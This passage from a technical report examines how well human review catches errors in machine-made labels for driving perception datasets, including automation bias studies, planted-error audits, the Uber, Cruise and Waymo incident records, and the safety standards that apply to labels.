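Most published audits are much smaller than these calculations require. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of those with human annotation or checking reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 items, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The survey recommends inspecting at least 500 items, which is enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about 2 percentage points. A sample of 500 is too small for much rarer errors, because finding none still leaves an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate.

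Recent datasets with machine-written labels show a similar range. For *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a vision-language model described driving videos and hypothetical events in them. People checked the descriptions for 100 random videos and found major errors or invented content in 14. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a larger audit of questions and answers about driving scenes. *EgoIntent* (2026) covers first-person videos of everyday tasks, which are closer to what a household robot would see.

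| Audit | Items checked | Items with errors | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching VLMs What to Say* | 100 | 14 | 7.9–22.4% |
| *CausalDriveBench* | 365 | 3 | 0.3–2.4% |
| *EgoIntent* | 756 | 32 | 3.0–5.9% |

The interval for the first dataset is an exact one calculated from its counts, while the other two papers report their own. *EgoIntent* warns that its interval does not account for similarity between samples from the same video, so the real uncertainty is larger. The rates are not comparable because each project defined errors differently. None of the rates measures how often a labeller leaves a road user without a box.

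A larger sample would not correct for inspectors who are too lenient or overlook errors. The creators of TACRED, a text dataset, inspected 300 examples and estimated that about 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. The survey of text datasets presents this as a warning about small samples, but chance alone is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, since 20 errors in 300 give an interval of roughly 4% to 10%. The original inspectors probably applied a more lenient standard or overlooked errors, and would have done the same with 3,000 examples.

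## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers miss some errors even when they work alone, and seeing the machine's answer first can make them miss more. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should reject it, and its strength depends partly on the reviewers' task.

### Accept, correct or label afresh

A reviewer can accept or reject each of the machine's labels, correct them, or label the scene from scratch without seeing them. The times below are rough estimates for one person labelling a KITTI image with nine objects. They are based on averages from the relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues: 2 seconds to judge the class of a box, 7.3 seconds to draw or correct a box, and 3.5 seconds to search an image for one of the seven classes.

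| Task | Exposes | Tends to miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Phantom objects, wrong classes, badly placed boxes | Omissions | 18 seconds |
| Correct | The same errors, plus omissions if reviewers also search the scene | Omissions, small position errors | 66 seconds, or 90 with a search |
| Label afresh | All of these, once somebody compares the new labels with the machine's | Objects that people also overlook | 90 seconds |

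Correcting probably takes less time than this, because the average of 7.3 seconds includes boxes that annotators drew from nothing.

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the Cityscapes training and validation images differently, and their results show how much the annotators' task can matter. Annotators saw the original boxes for the training images and only added missing objects, but they labelled the validation images from scratch. The table shows how many errors in the original labels each method revealed per 1,000 original boxes.

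| Error | Original boxes shown | Labelled from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 76 | 122 |
| Badly placed box | 22 | 123 |
| Wrong class | 0.4 | 6 |

The low numbers for badly placed boxes and wrong classes are expected because nobody asked the annotators of the training images to correct existing boxes. But they were looking for missing objects and still found over a third fewer than the annotators who started from scratch. Some of this difference may be because the images come from different cities.

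People who label from scratch also miss objects. In the validation images, 454 original boxes had no counterpart among the new labels. The researchers inspected them and rejected 212, but the other 242 marked real objects. Restoring most of these lowered the share of missing objects from 3.8% to 2.8%. A team should therefore have somebody examine each difference between the blind labels and the machine's, instead of treating the blind labels as the truth.

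### The effect of a suggested class

Annotators in the same project also judged what each box contained. They saw one suggested class, for example in the question "Is this object a car?", and could choose another class instead. To measure the effect of the suggestion, the researchers had 11 people judge 1,000 random objects per dataset again without a suggested class. For COCO, they used 1,000 objects from each group of classes, such as kitchen items.

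| Objects | Votes for the suggested class when people saw it | Votes for the same class when they did not | Difference | Difference after automatic correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO kitchen items | 90.2% | 73.4% | +16.8 | +7.2 |
| VOC | 91.5% | 84.5% | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| Cityscapes | 88.8% | 82.7% | +6.1 | +5.5 |
| KITTI | 86.8% | 88.6% | −1.8 | −1.5 |

The suggestion had a strong effect on kitchen items, a smaller one on Cityscapes and no measurable effect on KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues think the difference depends on how easy the classes are to tell apart. Their suggestions came from other annotators, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would trust a model's suggestions more or less.

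The automatic correction assumes that people who do not recognise the suggested class still accept it with a probability δ. If a share B of people really see a car, the share of votes for "car" is A = B + δ(1 − B). Solving for B gives:

- B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.1, the value used for Cityscapes, the correction lowers an 80% vote share to 78%. For VOC and kitchen items, the researchers used a simpler method that multiplies the suggested class's share by a fixed factor and then rescales all the shares. Neither method changes a unanimous vote, so neither can help when all 11 people accept the same wrong class. The results in the table are slightly optimistic because they include the objects used to tune the correction.

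Removing the suggestion avoids the problem, but people then took about twice as long to answer.

### When rejecting a label means more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task unrelated to driving to test whether people reject fewer suggestions when rejection creates work. The 2,784 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure presented as extracted by an AI, but the researchers had prepared the figures and made some of them wrong.

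Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other differences, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

Reviewers can be equally accurate and still leave worse labels, because an error they miss stays in the data, while a correct label they reject only gets a second look. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. This should help with driving labels too, since redrawing a box takes more effort than accepting it. Their percentages do not carry over, though, because reading a table is a different skill from searching a street scene.

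Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than the researchers' changes to the task. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This correlation doesn't prove that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work, but it is a reason not to have a labelling system reviewed only by the people who built it.

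Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Every group received suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have missed without them.

### Highlighting doubtful boxes

Another approach is to show reviewers where the machine is uncertain. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested this with 120 people recruited online, who each adjusted a detector's boxes in 15 driving images from the KITTI dataset. For half of the participants, the border of each box had a colour between blue and red that showed how uncertain the detector was about the box's position. The researchers relabelled the images themselves to obtain a reference.

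| Boxes | Average IoU with the reference | Review time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Original KITTI labels | 84.7% | – |
| Detector | 86.9% | – |
| Reviewers without colours | 88.3% | 26.7 seconds |
| Reviewers with colours | 89.0% | 24.8 seconds |

The colours improved IoU by 0.70 percentage points, or 0.4 standard deviations. This gain is small, but it increased the reviewers' improvement over the detector by about half. The benefit was concentrated in medium and difficult images, where it averaged 0.87 points. The evidence for the 7.2% gain in speed is weaker. That gain was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looked only for faster work, but not in a two-sided test.

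Without colours showing the detector's uncertainty, people were more likely to change low-uncertainty boxes than high-uncertainty ones, but the pattern reversed when the colours were shown. This reversal saves time if the uncertainty estimates are reliable, but reviewers may take a blue border, which marks low uncertainty, as a sign that the box needs no inspection. Participants who saw the colours did change fewer of the low-uncertainty boxes. The researchers recommend checking the uncertainty estimates carefully, regularly presenting some low-uncertainty boxes for explicit review, and tracking how often people correct them.

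The experiment did not test whether reviewers notice missing objects, because the score ignored objects without a box. The detector drew about six boxes per image, while the reference contains almost ten objects. Colours draw attention to existing boxes, which might make missing objects harder to notice. Participants also could not change the classes.

### Evidence that reviewers can stay critical

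Suggestions don't always make people uncritical. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students sorted tweets about government measures into four categories, such as "support" and "refute". On control tweets that experts had labelled, accuracy was 71% for the seven students who saw no suggestions, 91% for the seven who saw suggestions from a fixed model, and 83% for the seven who saw suggestions from a model that also learned from their answers.

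Students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become more trusting over time. They changed many suggestions, including 99 from "comment" to "unrelated". An acceptance rate of about 72% is also plausible given that the model was right on 68% of the expert-labelled tweets it had not been trained on.

The 91% accuracy is weaker evidence of critical thinking. The control tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model, and 97% of its suggestions for them were correct. A student who accepted every suggestion would therefore have scored 97%. One student in the third group accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second on each tweet, and the researchers removed that student's labels.

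Experts can follow bad advice too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI reduced their average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic tests. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 29 changed from wrong to right in line with the AI's advice, but 38 changed from right to wrong.

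Those 38 cases, or 7%, are the study's measure of automation bias. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may just reflect how much people's estimates vary from day to day. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. For label review, the results suggest that a tool can improve average box quality while still leading people to accept some errors they would have avoided alone.

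### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Control items can reveal blind acceptance only if some of the machine's suggestions for them are wrong. A team can plant errors among the labels and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 70% of the planted errors and report errors in 1% of the other labels:

- true error rate = 1% / 0.70 ≈ 1.4%

Even after the team repairs every reported error, about four in every 1,000 labels are still wrong.

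This calculation assumes that reviewers hardly ever reject correct labels. If they wrongly reject 0.3% of them, part of the reported 1% consists of false alarms, and the estimate becomes:

- true error rate = (1% − 0.3%) / (70% − 0.3%) ≈ 1.0%

The team can measure the false-alarm rate by including labels that experts have already confirmed.

It is hard to plant errors that are as difficult to spot as real ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants caught 82% of wrong figures that looked like typing errors, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for which figures counted. If a team planted only typing errors and all the real errors were the harder kind, it could estimate an error rate of 1.2% when the true rate was 3.2%.

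Objects that the machine actually missed are a better test of reviewers than omissions made by deleting its boxes. Deleting a box is the easiest way to plant an omission, but the machine had detected that object, so people will probably notice it more easily than the objects the machine misses. Once experts have found real omissions by labelling scenes from scratch, the team can give the machine's uncorrected labels for those scenes to reviewers who have not seen them before. It then has to keep the planted errors out of the finished dataset.

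The team also needs enough planted errors of each kind. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 60% to 79%. The estimated true error rate is then between 1.3% and 1.7%, before adding the uncertainty from the audit sample. Planting a lot of errors could distort the test, because reviewers may search harder when they expect to find errors.

### Labelling again without seeing the answer

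In blind second labelling, another person labels a random sample of reviewed scenes without seeing the machine's labels or the first reviewer's corrections. An expert then examines the differences to see what kinds of errors the ordinary review missed. This method avoids the need to imitate real errors, but it costs more per scene, so a team may use it only on a sample and let reviewers correct machine labels in the rest.

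Agreement between reviewers who have seen the same suggestion is much weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between reviewers who worked independently. In the experiment by Beck, Lee and colleagues, agreement on the control tweets was 0.48 among students who saw no suggestions and 0.78 among those who saw the fixed model's suggestions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Almost all the suggestions for these tweets were correct, but students who accepted wrong suggestions would have agreed just as much. *Bias in the Loop* warns that studies can overestimate label quality for this reason.

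### Fatigue and time targets

Most of these experiments were too short to show how people perform at the end of a shift. The box review took about 20 minutes and the emissions task about nine. The tweet experiment was longer. Accuracy among students without suggestions fell from 74% on the first hundred tweets to 68% on the second, while accuracy among students with suggestions from the fixed model rose from 90% to 92%. With only seven students in each group, the drop could be due to chance, and accepting good suggestions could have hidden fatigue in the group that received them.

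Regularly moving reviewers to a different task might help, but none of the experiments tested this directly. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that annotators settle into a rhythm when most suggestions are right. In their comparison without suggestions, they therefore mixed objects from all classes to keep people from repeating the same answer. Because they removed the suggestions and the repetition together, their result does not show how much mixing the classes would help on its own.

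Time targets can reward people for accepting errors. If judging a box takes 2 seconds and correcting it takes about 7, a reviewer with an hourly quota falls behind with every error they correct. Penquitt and colleagues set a much looser limit, giving annotators 20 seconds for each judgment of a class, about ten times what they needed on average.

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts changed correct judgments to wrong ones equally often with and without the countdown (19 out of 280). But their average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). The average error in the wrong changes was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, although with so few cases this difference could be due to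 chance.

In *Bias in the Loop*, the time participants spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds and attitudes, those who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Before setting a time target, a team should therefore measure how it affects the number of planted errors reviewers catch and the number of false alarms they raise.

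### When there is no single right answer

Some disagreements about labels come from unclear images rather than mistakes. For example, a distant figure may be too small to identify as a pedestrian or a rider. Penquitt and colleagues had at least 11 people judge each box and let them answer "can't solve". They collected more votes for unclear objects and kept each class's share of the votes as a soft label, such as 60% pedestrian and 40% rider.

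On KITTI, collecting 11 votes on an object took 18 seconds in total, while objects that needed 33 votes took 72 seconds. Exact ties were rare, though, occurring in only 30 of about 65,700 boxes.

Experts disagree about unclear objects too. Three experts rated the suggested class for about 200 KITTI objects, half of which the other annotators had found doubtful. The researchers sorted the ratings into "clearly", "maybe" and "not". An individual expert's rating fell into the same group as the experts' average 74% of the time, and the soft labels did so 68% of the time. When an object is unclear, a gold set based on one expert's opinion can count a reasonable answer as an error.

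How a team handles ambiguous objects can affect safety. For their final labels, Penquitt and colleagues kept only objects for which one class received more than half of the votes, and they attribute a 12.7% drop in labelled cars in the Cityscapes validation images to this filter. In training, the discarded cars would count as background. It would be safer to keep each box with its soft label or to mark a "don't care" area, since people who disagree about whether a figure is a pedestrian or a rider may still agree that somebody is there.

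Better rules can resolve some disagreements between reviewers. Saeeda and colleagues define a separate type of error for omitted cases that are rare or safety-critical and that the labelling guidelines do not cover. If reviewers repeatedly disagree about how to label people pushing bicycles, for example, a majority vote on each image could produce inconsistent labels. The team should add a rule for such cases and then check the labels it has already accepted.

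## What do incident records show?

After a crash or a traffic violation, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what an automated vehicle's software detected, second by second. Tracing the software's mistake back to the labels it learned from is much harder. Official reports on Uber's fatal crash in 2018, a Cruise collision in 2023 and three Waymo recalls in 2025 and 2026 describe what the software did wrong, but none gives a wrong or missing label as the cause.

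The reports neither establish nor rule out labelling errors as a cause, so these cases can't be cited as proven examples of them. The reports are more useful for separating failures to perceive, in which the software misses or misclassifies an object, from failures to respond, in which it detects the object but then predicts or acts wrongly.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any pedestrian crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

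| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
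| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The changes of class were a large part of the problem, because after each one the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path and usually assumed it was standing still. When the class briefly stayed the same, the software expected an object it had classed as a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane.

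Classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped only if the software had kept that classification. The software gave pedestrians an expected destination only when they were near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds, it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

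At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. The software then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added this delay out of concern about false alarms. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

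The log contains nothing about training, and it is consistent with several explanations for the unstable classes. Annotators may have labelled people pushing bicycles sometimes as pedestrians and sometimes as bicycles, in which case a model could have learned to switch between the two. A model could also switch because it had seen too few such people, because they were hard to recognise at night, or because of the way the software combined data from its sensors.

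The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's own software.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. This was a sensible repair because it makes a misclassification less dangerous, whatever its cause. For the same reason, a successful repair may reveal little about the original cause.

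### Recalls in which the software had detected the hazard

The manufacturer writes a report on each recall, and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes it. For a robotaxi company that owns its vehicles, a recall often means a software update or new limits on where the vehicles may drive.

| Recall | Vehicles or systems | What happened | Failure |
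|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | Predicted a bus's movement wrongly | To respond |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses, then drove on | To respond |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | To respond |
| Waymo, July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway lanes | To perceive, to respond, or both |

Every report has a field for the cause of the defect. Cruise entered "NR" ("not reported"), and Waymo left the field empty in all three of its reports. Public information about the causes comes from other parts of the reports.

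The robotaxi company Cruise recalled its software after one of its vehicles drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software at first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out. The software predicted that the hidden front would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The bus was actually slowing down, so the car braked too late.

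In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at a lower speed. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding.

The software had detected both the bus and the water, so a missing box for either can't explain the failures. Labels could still have contributed in other ways. Models that predict movement learn from labelled tracks, and some driving models learn from labels that name the right decision, such as those NVIDIA produces. A label that puts the hidden section of a bus in the wrong place, or one that marks driving slowly through water as correct, could teach the wrong response. Neither Cruise nor Waymo reports a labelling error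 of this kind.

### School buses and a remedy in doubt

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then passed them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and drive on.

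Waymo linked the behaviour to a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The feature for letting priority vehicles through was older and had not caused this problem before. Comparing releases can narrow down the cause. Here the comparison points to prediction and planning, but it doesn't show whether the new prediction method was trained on different data.

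Waymo installed a correction for school bus safety violations in all affected cars by November 17, 2025, and reported 12 related citations. The incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

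That majority is weaker evidence against the update than it appears, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, while almost a year passed between the update and the inquiry. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed ten buses a month before the update and three a month during nine school months afterwards. Then 27 of the 47 incidents, or 57%, would have happened after the update, even though the update cut the monthly number by 70%. To judge the effect, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses, which it has requested from Waymo. But any incidents after the update show that it did not fully solve the problem.

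Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation.

At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five human-driven cars also passed it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

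The assistant's answer was an instruction to one car at one moment, although it resembles a label. It would become a training label only if a developer saved such answers and trained a model on them. One person's hurried "No" could then teach the next version of the software that a bus with its stop arms out is not loading. There is no evidence that Waymo trains models on these answers, and a developer who did would have to check them as carefully as any other labels.

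### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes is the one most likely to involve a perception failure. Waymo decided on the recall in June 2026 and described it in a report dated July 2. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into construction zones. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. On May 18, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the software in these cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

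These explanations call for different investigations. If the software did not recognise the zone, an investigator should check how well it detects cones and signs, and then examine the training examples for them. If it recognised the zone but treated another hazard as more urgent, perfect labels for cones would not have prevented the mistake. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars each explanation covers.

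The description of the remedy also does not show whether any labels were corrected. Waymo updated the software to recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards and slow down when it detects that it may be in one. The better recognition could have come from corrected labels, more recordings, a larger model or a lower confidence threshold. Waymo also made operational changes to keep its cars away from planned construction zones and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

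The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere too and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

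*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, three days before the last three incidents. It also quotes an official description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which combines perception with response. The repeated failures suggest that Waymo's first repair was incomplete, but they don't show whether it failed to fix perception or response.

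A second recall filed on the same day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in one case, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. As with the Cruise bus, the software detected the officer at first but responded badly once the officer was out of view. Tests on single images would not expose this kind of failure, because each image could have perfect labels.

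### When the labelling instruction is the error

Recall reports contain little information about how developers make their labels, so accounts from labellers are useful. In 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla staff who labelled driving recordings had been told to disregard certain road signs. This account draws attention to a kind of error that most checks on labels would miss, though it can't show that a car later ignored a sign because of the instruction.

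Suppose a labelling guide excludes signs that forbid turning on red, which make up 5,000 of the 50,000 road signs in a dataset. Annotators who follow the guide and correctly label the other 45,000 signs have 100% recall by the guide's standard. Their recall over all 50,000 signs is 90%, and it is zero for signs that forbid turning on red.

None of the annotators has made a mistake. Two people who label the same image independently will agree. An auditor who applies the guide will find nothing wrong, and a gold set made under the same guide will leave out the same signs. A new annotator who hasn't read the guide properly and labels some of the signs may be the only person with a poor score.

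A disagreement check against a detector trained elsewhere would probably flag many of the unlabelled signs, but a reviewer who follows the guide has to reject those flags. If the developer then trains an automated verifier on reviewers' decisions, as Meta did for SAM 3, the verifier learns to reject them too.

An instruction of this kind can be reasonable, because the vehicle may get turning restrictions from a map, or another team may label the signs separately. Waymo's public dataset has a comparable rule that leaves some areas unlabelled on purpose. The instruction becomes dangerous when the people who wrote the guide assume that another part of the system will supply the information, and nobody has checked that it does.

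With machine labels, the instruction is a word list or prompt, which the model applies to every recording. VESPA's list, for example, had eight words and none for scooters or trams. Human annotators sometimes notice that a strange object has no suitable class and ask what to do with it, which an automatic labeller doesn't do.

To find these errors, a team has to review the guide or prompt itself. Somebody outside the labelling team can list everything the vehicle must react to, such as ramp closure signs, cones and an officer's hand signals, and identify the source of information about each. If that source is the labels, the guide must include the item. Audits of finished labels should also record objects that the guide excludes, so that the team can see how common they are.

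### Accidents involving robots

Much less public information is available about robot incidents. The best-known case that resembles a recognition error happened in November 2023, when an industrial robot killed a worker at a produce plant in South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, and the man was checking its sensor. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently misidentified him as a box.

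A report that a robot mistook a man for a box could describe very different failures. A camera model might have classified the man as a box, in which case its training examples would be worth investigating. But a robot that handles only boxes may not use labels at all. It may grip whatever interrupts a light beam or reaches a certain height on the conveyor, and better training data would not make such a robot safer.

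Accidents with industrial robots also raise questions more basic than perception, such as why the arm had power while somebody was within its reach. A fence with a switch that cuts the power protects people whether or not a camera recognises them. Investigators can therefore make a useful recommendation without examining the perception software or recording any evidence about its labels. Robots in homes and on pavements usually have no fence, so the quality of their perception matters more.

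### What would connect a failure to a label?

The recall form was designed for parts such as brakes and airbags. It has fields for the component, its part number and its supplier, including the supplier's country. It has no specific place for a labelling company or the developer of a foundation model, though either could be an important supplier of a perception system. The obvious place to describe a labelling error is the field for the cause, which was empty in Waymo's three reports.

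NHTSA can demand much more when it investigates. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) contains 12 numbered requests to Waymo about school buses. NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation, the software version, the predicted paths of other road users, the causes of each incident, the results of all related tests, and every relevant design change since March 2020. It also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses.

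None of the 12 requests mentions training data or labels. However, NHTSA defined the system broadly enough to include data stored outside the vehicle, so Waymo could have included a change to its labels among the design changes. An explicit question about labels would be more reliable, because a company may not think of a new labelling prompt as a design change.

An investigator who wanted to test a labelling explanation would need several more records.

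| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data and detection scores | Did the software miss the object, or respond wrongly to it? |
| Versions of the model and its training set | Which labels did this model learn from? |
| Origin of each label, including the labelling model, prompt, threshold and human changes | How did a wrong or missing label arise? |
| The labelling guide used at the time | Did the label follow an instruction? |
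| Audit results and rejected flags | Had somebody already noticed the problem? |

Sensor data are the first thing to check, because some failures have nothing to do with recognition. In January 2026, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries, and the investigation is still open. The recording could show when the child first became visible and when the software detected them. If these times are almost the same, the labels are an unlikely explanation, and it would be more useful to examine the car's speed near a school. A long delay would be a reason to look at the training data.

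Next, the investigator has to find similar scenes in the training set. Searching the labels won't work if the suspected fault is a missing label. For closed freeway lanes, road authorities' construction records can show where and when cones were in place. Experts can then label a random sample of these scenes without seeing the machine's labels. If the original labels omit 30% of the cones at closures and 2% of cones elsewhere, they have a systematic error that could have contributed to the failure.

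To show that incorrect labels caused the failure, the developer has to train the model again. Suppose the original software fails to recognise the closure in 40 of 50 replayed scenes, and a new model trained on corrected labels fails in only 5. The labels may not explain the improvement, because training a model twice on the same data can also give different results. The developer therefore also needs to retrain the model with the original labels for comparison. If that model still fails in about 40 scenes, the labels were probably an important cause, but if it also fails in only 5, they probably were not. Repeating both kinds of training several times would make the result more reliable.

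This test is possible only if the developer has kept the old training set, labels and training software. If the labels came from a commercial model on somebody else's servers, the supplier may have replaced that model by the time of the investigation, so the developer can't check how it would label the scene. A record of the prompt, the exact model version and the original output would at least show what the student was trained on.

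## What do regulators and standards require?

Whether a developer has to keep such records depends on the product and the country. Most rules for automated driving concern how the finished vehicle behaves and how its manufacturer manages risk. None of the rules discussed below sets a maximum share of wrong labels. An assessor is most likely to see evidence about labels in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

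### Voluntary standards

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A developer who ignored a voluntary standard may still have to explain why after a crash. Five standards are relevant to labels.

| Standard | Subject | Relevance to data and labels | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Has a clause on data | Safety requirements for the dataset, and proof that the labels meet them |
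| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a fault | Poor training data can cause them | Conditions that trigger failures, and test results for them |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Safety cases for autonomous products | Lists flaws in training data to consider | The safety case and an independent assessment of it |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series (from 2024) | Data quality for machine learning in any industry | Covers quality measures and the labelling process | Measured quality, labelling rules and records of checks |
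| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Covers software tools, but not labels as such | An analysis of the labelling model as a tool |

ISO 21448 suits label errors because it applies even when nothing is broken. If a detector misses wheelchair users because its training labels omitted them, the sensors and software are still working as built. The developer has to look for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Finding this failure depends on someone thinking of wheelchair users or happening to encounter one during a test drive.

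ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, deals with the dataset itself. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm turn its guidelines into a procedure for collecting, annotating, curating and maintaining perception datasets. They look for hazards that a dataset's shortcomings could cause and set safety requirements for the data. A team using machine labels might find, for example, that missing labels could lead to a collision with a wheelchair user at night. It could then require a minimum label recall for wheelchair users in night scenes and audit enough of those scenes to check it.

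ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs. ISO also considered a second part with general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but by March 2026 it listed this as an abandoned proposal.

### The labelling model as a software tool

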